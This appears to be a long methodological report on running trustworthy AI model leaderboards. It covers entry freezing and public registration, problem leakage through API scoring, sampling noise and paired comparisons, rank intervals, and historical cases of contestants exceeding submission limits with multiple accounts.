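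First Proof (2026) reports that mathematicians used a procedure of this kind to test five AI systems on ten research problems. Each system had 24 hours between October 2 and 5 and worked without human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions on October 8 and 9, and the organisers published the full record on October 14, including source code, costs and system logs. The published results ranged from nine problems solved by the best system to none by the worst.

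The project's first round had much looser rules. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers posted ten problems online and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. The AI systems solved at least six, but in some cases it was hard to tell how much the mathematicians guiding them had contributed. Entrants ran their own systems, so nobody else could tell what had counted as an attempt.

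### Why the list must be public before scoring

Freezing stops an entrant from changing an entry but not from hiding it. Suppose a provider freezes five variants, the organiser scores each once on the 200-problem board used earlier, and only the best appears in the ranking. With a correlation of 0.5 between the variants, the published score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, even though every entry was frozen. Meta could gain in the same way from its private variants on Chatbot Arena.

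A limit of one entry doesn't help if entrants may withdraw after seeing their scores. Suppose a provider has a single model that solves 60% of the problems in the long run. The provider knows this figure roughly from private tests and withdraws whenever the leaderboard score is lower. The scores it publishes will average 0.8 standard errors above the true rate, which is again about 2.8 points, the same gain as from entering five variants.

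Publishing a bare list of entries before scoring takes almost no work and makes both tricks visible. If readers see five entries listed in June and only one result in July, they can ask what happened to the other four. If the list comes out with the results, they can't tell that an entry is missing. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers release a manifest after the event with every submission's version, settings and failures, and any exclusions with reasons. That is useful, but readers would have to trust the organisers to record their own omissions.

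Some providers won't want to announce an unreleased model, so the list can give the provider's name, the number of entries and a hash of each, and leave out the model names until the results are published. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A provider that registers several entries should also name the one that counts for its rank. Otherwise its best-scoring entry still sets its rank, even though readers can see how many it submitted.

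No registration rule can stop a provider from staying away when it expects to do badly. But the provider must decide before it knows how lucky its score will be, so staying away doesn't inflate scores the way withdrawal does.

The list also works only if the organisers know who is behind each entry. AIMS registered teams by email and asked for each member's name, affiliation, and Codabench and Hugging Face accounts. Each person could join only one team, and teams were limited to six members. This stops one person from entering under ten names, but it is less effective against an organisation, since a company with 60 willing employees could field ten teams. A leaderboard that ranks companies' models should count all entries under common ownership together.

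The Stanford contest otherwise differed from a single-attempt board. Participants wrote code to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. Over three months, they received a score for every submission, each based on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded responses. Registration therefore limited the number of teams but not the number of submissions. The top ten teams also have to publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so a team can see its place and then drop out by withholding its code. Marking that team as withdrawn, instead of moving up everyone below it, would keep the record complete.

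### The K Prize

The K Prize is the clearest coding example of entries being frozen before the problems existed. Konwinski objected that SWE-bench's test set was public. He added that hiding it would not have been enough, because its issues came from GitHub projects that most models train on extensively. So his team adapted SWE-bench's issue-gathering software and planned to run it only after the submission deadline.

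Entries closed in March 2025. Kaggle already had a leaderboard, but Konwinski said the real scores would come from a test set his team had yet to collect. Tuning an entry against the early leaderboard would have taught a team nothing about the final issues. Konwinski planned to announce winners on June 11, but the result came on July 24, in his post that appears in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* (2025). That was more than four months after the freeze, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. The winner, who worked alone in Brazil, closed 9 of 120 issues and received $50,000. No later round seems to have followed.

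The contest accepted only open-source code and open-weight models, and entries ran offline on Kaggle's machines. According to early discussion of the contest, entries could use four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and roughly four to six minutes per issue. Restricting entries this way was part of the contest's purpose. In Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, Konwinski said he hoped that prize money for small developers would encourage "small AI".

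Contamination probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between 7.5% and the roughly 55% that the best system on SWE-bench Verified had reached when Konwinski announced the prize. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a tool for finding contaminated problems. Excluding those problems lowered the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by at most 11.8% of their value, and a drop of that size would take 55% to about 48.5%. The largest drop on a harder benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, was 55.9%, which would still leave about 24%. The tool may miss some contamination, but it would have to miss a great deal for contamination to explain most of the gap.

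The size of the models is a better explanation. Four L4 processors have 96 gigabytes of memory between them, too little for the largest open models. In the comparison by Badertdinov and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, did little better than the K Prize winner on either SWE-rebench's fresh issues or SWE-bench Verified. The winner therefore did about as well as one would expect from a model of that size, with or without contamination.

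The winning score is also imprecise. Nine out of 120, or 7.5%, has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. An entry that would close 4% of issues in the long run has about a 5% chance of closing nine or more out of 120, so a few dozen entries of that quality could easily have produced the winning score. Freezing stops each team from picking its luckiest score, but the highest score among 616 teams will still partly reflect luck.

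Collecting issues after the deadline leaves one loophole. An entrant could find bugs in popular projects early, prepare a model for them, and report them only once entries had closed. This would be slow and gain little if the organisers draw issues from many projects. The organisers can make it harder still by excluding issues that entrants or their colleagues reported or fixed.

### The LLM Olympiad proposal

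Cruz and Aji would hide more than the K Prize did. Teams would know the rules but not the type of task, such as extracting facts from text or reasoning, so they would have to prepare a broadly capable model. Hiding the type of task matters less for a coding leaderboard, whose readers want to know about coding in particular. Such a leaderboard could still hide the mix of contest problems, bug fixes and programming languages until entries are frozen, so that nobody can tailor an entry to it.

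Tasks would come from an open call, and contributors normally couldn't enter a model in the same round. A small committee would choose among the proposals, screen them for near-copies of published material and look for loopholes in the scoring. It would then put the tasks and scoring code in an encrypted archive and publish the archive's hash. Once the organisers release the archive, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows that nobody has altered a question or test since the hash was published. A match can't show whether anyone read the questions early, so Cruz and Aji also rely on restricted access and on separate groups for setting the rules, choosing tasks, running the harness and writing the report.

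Any large set of hidden tests will contain some errors, and correcting them after the freeze gives the organisers an opportunity to favour someone. The proposed change-control policy therefore allows organisers to change the tests only if they disclose the bug, fix it, and rerun every submission, including those that the bug didn't seem to affect. If the organisers of a coding leaderboard keep the programs that each model wrote, they can run the corrected tests on those programs without asking any model for a new answer.

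A pilot would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. The suggested stages add up to 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of scoring, with the tasks and code to follow a few weeks after the results. With at least 1,000 questions in total, chance would shift a score by only a point or two. The choice of tasks is a bigger weakness. Cruz and Aji concede that rankings may reflect "which capabilities the task committee happened to include", and they recommend publishing results for each task as the main format.

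Cruz and Aji acknowledge other limits too. A model may have trained on a close paraphrase of a sealed problem. Central scoring removes differences between teams' setups, but a bug in the shared harness then affects everyone. The event would need organisers whom entrants trust, and people willing to write good tasks in confidence for a contest with no reputation yet. Nobody has run a pilot. Cruz and Aji give good evidence that current rankings have these problems, but it is unknown whether their protocol would fix them.

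### What can be frozen in open and closed models

An open-weight model is a set of files, so the organiser can store it with the code, prompt and settings in a container (a software package that runs the same way on different machines) and publish the container's hash. Anyone who doubts the score can download the same files a year later, check them against the hash and repeat the test. The score may differ a little by chance, but a matching hash proves that the entry is the same.

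A closed model stays on the provider's servers. The organiser can record a version name and the provider's promise not to change anything until scoring ends. Cruz and Aji point out that the service behind a version name can drift, pass requests through undisclosed components or behave differently under heavy load, sometimes without the provider intending it. They would rank closed models separately and label those results as less certain.

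| | Open weights, run by the organiser | Closed model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| What the organiser holds | Model files, code and settings | A version name |
| Evidence that nothing changed | A matching hash | The provider's promise and some repeated questions |
| Who sees the problems | The organiser | The organiser and the provider |
| Repeating the test later | Anyone with the hardware | Only while the provider offers that version |

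Cruz and Aji call the repeated questions consistency probes. The harness sends some questions twice and flags answers that differ. This is a weak test for coding because even an unchanged model's results vary from run to run, so the organiser would have to compare pass rates. With 100 runs at the start of the window and 100 at the end, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to 7 points, so an upgrade that raised the pass rate by five points would usually go unnoticed. A short window is better protection because it gives the provider less time to change the model.

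### What scoring through an API gives away

To get an answer from a closed model, the organiser has to send the problem to the provider's servers, where the provider can store it along with the model's reply. The organiser keeps the hidden tests, but the provider's engineers could still solve the problem themselves, or have a stronger model do it, and add the solution to the training data. A contract can forbid this, but the organiser can't check from outside whether the provider complies.

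After one API run, the problem is no longer held out from that provider. If the organiser uses it again for the provider's next model, a higher score could come from a better model or from memory of the problem. Memory may help a lot when hidden tests check details that the problem leaves out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had extra information needed to pass such tests.

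The organiser should freeze every entry on the leaderboard before sending out the first request, because running an entry exposes the problems to its provider. If one of a provider's entries runs on Monday and the organiser accepts another from the same provider on Friday, the provider's engineers will have had access to the problems for four days.

Agents spread the problems further, because many entrants build them on someone else's model. ProofCouncil, the harness that came first in First Proof's October test, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also took part directly, so OpenAI's model received the problems through two entries. A university team's agent can also reveal a whole problem set to a provider that hasn't entered the ranking.

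AIMS allowed participants' code to call models from five companies through a proxy that blocked all other outgoing traffic, so the code could not send hidden questions straight to its author. But participants used their own API keys, and some providers let account holders view past requests, so participants could have read the questions there. Organisers can prevent this by supplying the keys themselves, but then they have to pay for the calls.

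The safest policy is to use each problem in a single window and then publish it, but this gives up the chance to test later models on the same set. An organiser who wants to keep using a set can reserve it for open-weight models running offline. This would exclude closed models, because running one even once would expose the problems.

### Registering the analysis as well as the entries

Even after entries are frozen, organisers can change the ranking by changing how they score them. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, compared two systems that identify how the people, places and other things named in a document are related. They measured how much better each system did when two related names were in the same sentence than when they were further apart. With the original answer key, this gap was 0.031 larger for the first system than for the second. With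 a revised key that filled in missing answers, it was 0.005 smaller, although neither system's predictions had changed.

That second difference is well within chance, so the new key turned a clear difference into a tie more than it reversed the order. The systems were also retrained copies of published ones. Still, a researcher who had seen both results could have chosen the more favorable one. Lu and colleagues recorded 13 changes of order in all, ten of which came from the choice of threshold at which a prediction counts.

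Their registration covers the analysis instead of the entries. They declared hypotheses and scoring choices in advance, kept the predictions that failed, and labelled the choices they made after the freeze. They also logged 147 timestamped amendments, a number that could suggest the registration didn't constrain them much. Readers can still see, for example, that the margin for one important comparison was chosen after the freeze, and can trust that comparison less.

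The same issue arises on a coding leaderboard whenever someone finds a faulty test. Suppose entry A solves 120 of 200 problems and entry B solves 118. The organiser then finds faulty tests in six problems, four of which A had solved and one of which B had solved. Removing those six problems puts B ahead by 117 to 116. An organiser who can see the scores while deciding which problems are faulty can therefore choose the winner.

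Corrections can matter much more than this. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version. Tests should therefore be corrected, but under a rule registered before scoring. Someone who can't see the results should decide which problems are faulty, and each decision should apply to every entry.

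If two scoring rules both seem reasonable, the organiser can register both and call two entries tied when the rules rank them differently. Lu and colleagues recommend something similar. On translation tests, their method declared ties in all 14 cases where the choice of scoring rule changed the order, but on held-out data it did so in only 73% of such cases. Human ratings contradicted 66% to 88% of its ties, depending on the language pair. Single scoring rules did about as badly, so these false ties are a weak reason to prefer using one rule.

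## Getting a reliable ranking from single attempts

Registration and freezing stop entrants from picking their luckiest score, but the one score they receive still depends partly on luck. If a model solves a problem half the time, a single attempt earns either full credit or none. The choice of problems also adds luck, because a different hundred problems of the same kind would have suited some models better and others worse. An organiser can measure and reduce both effects without giving entrants extra attempts.

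### Two sources of noise

Suppose the organiser draws r samples from an entry on each of N problems and averages the results. The variance of the entry's score, which is the square of its standard error, is then:

(variance of solve rates across problems + average within-problem variance / r) / N

A problem's solve rate is the chance p that one sample solves it. The first term, the variance in p between problems, is large if the model solves some problems reliably and others never. The within-problem variance is p(1 − p), which is largest for problems the model solves about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split by treating the problems as a random draw from a much larger pool. That assumption suits a live leaderboard, whose readers want to know how a model will do on problems it hasn't seen.

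If a model always solves 44 of 100 problems, solves another 32 half the time, and never solves the other 24, its pass rate is 60%. The variance of its solve rates across problems is 0.16, and the average within-problem variance is 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08. With one sample per problem, the standard error is √(0.24 / 100), or about 4.9 points. Eight samples per problem reduce it to √(0.17 / 100), or about 4.1 points, and unlimited samples would leave it at 4.0. Using 200 problems with one sample each reduces it to about 3.5 points with a quarter of the runs needed for eight samples on 100 problems, so adding problems helps more than adding samples.

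Repeated samples can also make a score look more precise than it is. Eight samples on each of 100 problems produce 800 results, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 4.1. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU using 100 prompt wordings. When they counted every answer to every wording as a separate observation, the ranking clearly separated the models, but when they treated the test's 57 subjects as the observations, the possible ranks of several models overlapped.

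Related problems can cause a similar error. Miller studied three tests with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. The effect can be small for GitHub issues. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between issues from the same project, their correction to the top score on SWE-bench Verified changed only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

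### Comparing two models problem by problem

A ranking depends on the gaps between scores, and two models that face the same problems share some of their luck. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each problem before averaging. The variance of the gap is then:

(variance of the difference in solve rates + sum of the two within-problem variances / r) / N

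Suppose a second model has the same two variances, 0.16 and 0.08, and the models' solve rates correlate at 0.75 because mostly the same problems are hard for both. The variance of the difference in solve rates is then 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.08. The table shows the standard errors on 100 problems, in percentage points.

| Samples per problem | One model's score | Gap, unpaired | Gap, paired |
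|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Extra samples help much more when comparing two models on the same problems than when scoring one model. Going from one sample to eight reduces the standard error of a single score by 16% and that of the paired gap by 35%. New problems improve precision more per run, since 800 problems with one sample each would bring the standard error of the paired gap down to 1.7 points. But a live leaderboard gets a limited number of new problems each month, while only its budget limits extra samples. Once an organiser has used every suitable problem, repeated sampling is the main way left to make the ranking more precise.

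With one sample per problem, two models can be compared by hand. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, model A solves 15 that model B fails, and B solves 9 that A fails. The other 76 don't favour either model. If the two were equally good, each of the 24 disagreements would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would happen about 31% of the time. The six-point lead is therefore weak evidence that A is better. This calculation is McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that includes it among several tests for comparing models from their problem-level results.

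The invented numbers above are close to real measurements. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. On most tests, the standard error of a paired gap was about the same as that of one model's score, as in the first row of the table. Sampling usually added more noise to the gap than the choice of problems did. On HumanEval, an older coding test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models needed an 11-point gap for the difference to be significant at the 5% level without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

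Wang also explains why one error bar per model can't cover every comparison. Two near-copies make almost the same mistakes, so a gap too small to distinguish unrelated models can still distinguish them. If organisers publish each entry's result on every problem, readers can test any pair. Publishing several samples per problem also lets readers separate the two kinds of noise.

### One entry, several samples

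Even if each entrant can submit only once, the organiser can run the frozen entry several times on every problem, starting each run from scratch, and publish only the average once all the runs are finished. The entrant can't choose among the results or learn anything between runs. The average is still a pass@1 score, because the model gets no verdict that it could use in its next answer, whereas it would if retries were allowed.

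This protection depends on counting every valid run and fixing the number of runs in advance. An organiser who adds runs only when a favourite is narrowly behind gives that entry another chance to get lucky. The organiser must also be able to run the model, because entrants who submit finished programs provide only one sample per problem, which leaves nothing to average. For a closed model, extra runs cost more but leak little new information, because the provider's servers received the problems on the first run.

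Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word, as a way to reduce noise with less compute. Miller's example is a true/false test on which a model's solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across questions is 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, so the variance across questions alone rises to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, but averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce the noise.

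### How much coding agents vary between runs

Coding agents' scores vary between runs even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings each. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Temperature zero didn't reduce the variation, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

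Small differences early in a run can decide whether it succeeds. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and solved the problem.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and ten draws from a bell curve usually span about three standard deviations, so chance would produce ranges of this size. Sampling accounts for about a quarter of a single score's variance for Devstral-2 in the simpler harness, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and about half for DeepSWE-preview in the other harness, which averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

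Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They treat the 500 problems as fixed, so 36 runs can show which agent is better on those problems, but not which would be better on 500 new ones. With the paired variance of 0.08 used above, the choice of problems alone leaves a standard error of √(0.08 / 500), or 1.3 points, however many runs the organiser makes. A lead would have to reach about 2.5 points to be convincing evidence that the agent would also be better on new problems.

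*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied the opposite extreme, many runs on one task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The researchers ran three agents with two models 52 times each, then repeated the test with a larger model.

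Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the averages of the six original combinations differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a single combination. When the researchers compared three-run averages for two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that detecting the gain from the larger model would take about 21 runs of each model, and that distinguishing two agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

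Those figures apply to a single task. A leaderboard averages over many, so luck on any one problem matters much less, and the figures don't show how many samples it needs per problem. They also come from the widest gaps, chosen after the results were known, so a typical pair would need more runs. The study is more useful as a warning to teams that choose an agent by trying it a few times on their own task. Repeating one task also can't show whether a lead will last. On flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 between-run standard deviations.

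### Testing a real top three

Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of language models, has stopped scoring new models on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, because the scores had become too high to be informative. In its table of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 90.52%, Claude Fable 5 second with 89.78% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 89.48%. Vals AI gives the number of problems as "over 1000".

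With 1,000 problems, the leader's score of 90.52% has a standard error of √(0.9052 × 0.0948 / 1,000), or about 0.93 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models has about the same standard error, so a lead must be about 1.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. The first model leads the second by only 0.74 points and the third by 1.04. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.74 points about 42% of the time. The top four models, including Claude Opus 5 in fourth place with 89.03%, are statistically tied. A Bonferroni correction for comparing the leader with all 142 other entries raises the required lead to about 3.3 points, which leaves roughly the top 17 models tied.

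The rule of thumb might be too strict for the top two, which are versions of the same model and probably fail many of the same problems. Their 0.74-point gap would be convincing if they disagreed on no more than about 14 of the 1,000 problems. Problem-level results would show how often they disagree, but the table gives only totals. For models that disagree as often as the rule of thumb implies, a test would need about 12,000 problems with one sample each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small.

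Vals AI also confuses the two kinds of noise when it calculates error bars. For tests that it runs once, it calculates the standard error across problems. This includes the randomness of the model's answers, because each pass or fail depends on it, but Vals AI says it is left out. For two tests that it runs several times, it calculates the standard error across runs, which leaves out the luck of which problems are in the test. In the earlier 100-problem example, this method would give an error bar of 1.0 point for eight runs instead of 4.1.

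### Choosing the number of problems and samples

Before scoring anything, an organiser should decide how precise the ranking needs to be, starting with the smallest gap worth detecting. A useful test is whether the gap would change a reader's choice. In the Vals AI table, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than a tenth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1, so few buyers would choose between them based on a one-point difference in score.

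For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of problems needed is:

N = 7.85 × (V + W / r) / gap²

V is the variance of the difference in solve rates, W is the sum of the two models' within-problem variances, and the gap is a fraction, such as 0.05 for five points. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the chance of detection. With V at 0.08 and W at 0.16, as in the earlier example, the formula gives these rounded numbers of problems:

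| Smallest gap to detect | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 130 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 points | 750 | 500 | 350 | 250 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 1,400 | 980 | 700 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 3,100 | 2,200 | 1,600 |

The organiser can estimate V and W from an earlier round in which every entry had several samples per problem. If c of r samples pass on a problem, c(r − c) / (r(r − 1)) estimates the within-problem variance for that problem, and the average over all problems gives one model's share of W. Wang shows with a simulation that this is much more accurate than looking at how the total score varies over a few runs. To estimate V, the organiser subtracts one model's average result from the other's on each problem, takes the variance of these differences across problems, and subtracts W / r.

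Most live leaderboards can't detect small gaps between entries. With the values above, the smallest gap SWE-rebench could reliably detect using its 57 problems from February 2026, run five times each, is about 12 points. Even unlimited runs would only lower this to about 10.5. With 110 problems and five runs each, it would be about 9 points. An organiser with so few problems should publish the leaderboard's detection limit beside the ranking, or combine several batches before ranking closely matched entries.

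Making the problems very hard usually doesn't make a small set reliable for ranking models. If models almost always fail, the results usually don't show which is better, and once several models solve some of the problems, chance affects their scores as usual. Some people argue that small sets of very hard problems are good enough because nobody solves them by guessing. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, where one success would be impressive.

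### Declaring ties and publishing rank intervals

A ranking of many entries involves many comparisons, and some will look convincing by chance. Holm's procedure corrects for this. For ten comparisons, it tests the most convincing result against a threshold of 5% / 10, the next against 5% / 9, and so on. It stops at the first result that fails, and that comparison and all the remaining ones count as ties.

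Chandrahas applied this procedure to published MMLU scores for nine models. Even with the test's 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models' answers question by question, which a paired test requires. Such a test might have separated some of these models. On leaderboards with a few hundred problems, ties between neighbours should be much more common, as they were in the audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

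The same comparisons give each entry a rank interval, the range of ranks consistent with the evidence. An entry's best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better entries, and its worst is the total number of entries minus the number of clearly worse ones. Suppose five entries are tested on 100 problems with five samples each, and every pair has the variances used above. The standard error of a gap is then about 3.3 points. A Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs, which is slightly stricter than Holm's procedure, raises the required lead to about 9.4 points.

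| Entry | Score | Clearly better entries | Clearly worse entries | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 66% | None | Ivy, Juniper | 1–3 |
| Gum | 63% | None | Ivy, Juniper | 1–3 |
| Hazel | 61% | None | Juniper | 1–4 |
| Ivy | 52% | Fir, Gum | None | 3–5 |
| Juniper | 50% | Fir, Gum, Hazel | None | 4–5 |

Hazel is tied with both Fir and Ivy, although Fir is clearly better than Ivy. Dividing the list into tiers therefore hides some of the evidence. Xu and colleagues keep adding entries to a tier as long as the intervals of all its members share at least one rank. In this table, their rule would put Ivy in the top tier, because the first four intervals all include rank 3. Publishing the intervals avoids this problem. If a prize has to go to one entry, the rules can include a tie-break on new problems.

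The reliability of the intervals also depends on how they are calculated. The bootstrap, a common shortcut, repeatedly draws random samples of the problems with replacement and ranks the entries on each sample. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests. Xu and colleagues draw smaller samples to avoid this weakness. Organisers should also state the confidence level, because it affects how many entries are in the leading group. Xu and colleagues' leading group of 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified is based on 80% intervals, and it grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and 29 with 99%.

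On very large test sets, even a trivial gap may be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether one model is better than another by more than a chosen indifference margin, such as two points. The organiser should register the margin with the other scoring rules before scoring begins.

All of these intervals assume that the organiser calculates them once, after a planned number of problems. Many live leaderboards update the ranking as results arrive, which makes a false winner more likely to appear by chance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

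Their solution uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, on each new problem, that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, no matter how often someone checks. Five entries make 20 ordered pairs, so the simplest version declares one model better than another only when that pair's gambler reaches 20 / 0.05, or 400 units.

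This lets an organiser stop scoring an entry as soon as its place is clear enough, which saves money. But the list of entries must be fixed from the start, so the method doesn't suit a leaderboard that adds new models halfway through a batch. An organiser who scores every entry on the whole batch and publishes the results together can use the ordinary intervals.

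## Checking that the rules held and that the scores are valid

Rank intervals measure only the effect of luck on rankings, so organisers have to check separately whether entrants secretly took extra attempts and whether faulty tests rejected correct programs.

### The Baidu case

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in image recognition. Research teams could submit their systems' results to a test server up to twice a week, to be scored on 100,000 images with secret labels. On June 2, 2015, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. The limit allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period in March.

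The organisers noticed the irregularities on May 14, after five and a half months, and contacted the team three days later. In its first public notice, on May 19, ImageNet wrote that the matter had been "brought to our attention", so the discovery may have come from a tip rather than from monitoring. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. News reports described this request as a ban.

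Baidu at first called the excess an "honest mistake", as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. After an internal inquiry, it announced that it had dismissed a team leader who had directed junior engineers to break the limit. Wu, the dismissed scientist, denied cheating in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). He read "you" in the upload page's rule, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", as one person. By that reading, the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions in half a year. But five people would not have needed 30 accounts, and they could have made only ten submissions in the week when the team made more than 40. Wu conceded that the team had exceeded ten a week on two occasions.

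The wording was still ambiguous. For the contest later that year, ImageNet stated the limit per team. Each team could submit results from up to five algorithms, and changing an algorithm's parameters did not make it a new one.

Luck across the extra submissions probably doesn't explain Baidu's whole lead. Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, 0.22 points below Google's 4.8%. With 100,000 images, the standard error of such a rate is about 0.07 points. By the earlier formula for the best of several variants, choosing the best of 200 equally good versions would gain about 0.18 points if their scores were independent, and about 0.06 if they correlated at 0.9. The organisers also warned that a team with so many scores can use the test data to decide what to develop next. Nobody has estimated how much Baidu gained from that.

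### One entrant, several accounts

Many teams have several accounts for innocent reasons. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, describe a contest for AI agents that do industrial maintenance work. Every team member had to enrol individually on Codabench, the platform that hosted the contest, and 78 of the 149 teams listed more than one account. Each team was limited to 50 submissions, but the platform recorded accounts rather than teams, so the organisers had to match the two by hand. Patel and colleagues recommend either shared team accounts or a public record of which member submitted what.

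The same mismatch can put one team on a leaderboard several times. In a forum thread, *One team, multiple accounts* (CheLixuan, 2020), a team explained that it held three places in an object-detection contest by accident, because its members had assumed that the site would merge accounts with the same team name. The organisers merged them manually for the final ranking. In another contest, a participant asked whether the limit of five test submissions applied to a team or to each member (zhentingwang (2022), in *Max submission times for test phase*). An organiser replied that the platform counted submissions per participant, which slightly favoured large teams, and that recruiting extra members to exploit this would break the rules. The organisers later announced a policy change.

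Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. In *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, a look back on four years of image-recognition contests, Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) report some evidence that competitors registered several accounts to get around the limit on evaluations. They couldn't prove it, so they took no action.

*SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a contest on detecting food hazards, allowed each user one submission in the final phase. The organisers report that some participants registered more than once. They left the suspicious accounts in the ranking because finding all of them would have been impractical, and removing some would probably have taught the rest to hide better. That decision is understandable, but it left honest entrants with one submission each against rivals with several. Organisers in this position could at least publish the number of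 suspicious accounts, without naming them, so that readers know how far to trust the ranking.

*The 2nd International StepUP Competition for Biometric Footstep Recognition* (Larracy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that required each of its 26 teams to register with an institutional email address and limited each team to 50 submissions. The organisers still found a handful of accounts that had submitted similar files at similar times. Three of these were in the top five. The organisers asked the three for their source code and model weights, then disqualified all of them for using multiple accounts to exceed the limit.

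A strict limit makes a second account more valuable. On the earlier example's 200-problem board, where scores correlate at 0.5, an entrant with one scoring run gains about 1.4 points on average by secretly taking another and keeping the better score. An entrant with 87 runs gains only about 0.6 points by doubling that number. Organizers who move to one run per entrant should therefore expect more evasion and check identities more carefully.

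| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person with several accounts | Colleagues or friends who lend their names |
| One limit per organisation | A company that spreads its runs over many employees | Contractors and partners outside the organisation |
| Comparing submissions and their timing | Copies and near-copies sent from different accounts | Versions altered enough to look unrelated |
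| Asking for code and model files | Accounts that cannot show independent work | Closed models, whose files the provider will not share |
| Public log of every scoring run | Entrants with unusually many runs, and scores missing from the ranking | The people behind each account, and runs made in private |

Some of these checks also affect honest entrants. A limit on a whole university would make unrelated research groups share one entry. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) hosts a benchmark server that permits one test evaluation of the final system, blocks updates for two weeks after each submission and prohibits registering with a second email address. Its operators threaten to ban users or entire internet domains. A domain ban would be a strong deterrent, but it could punish hundreds of people for one person's conduct.

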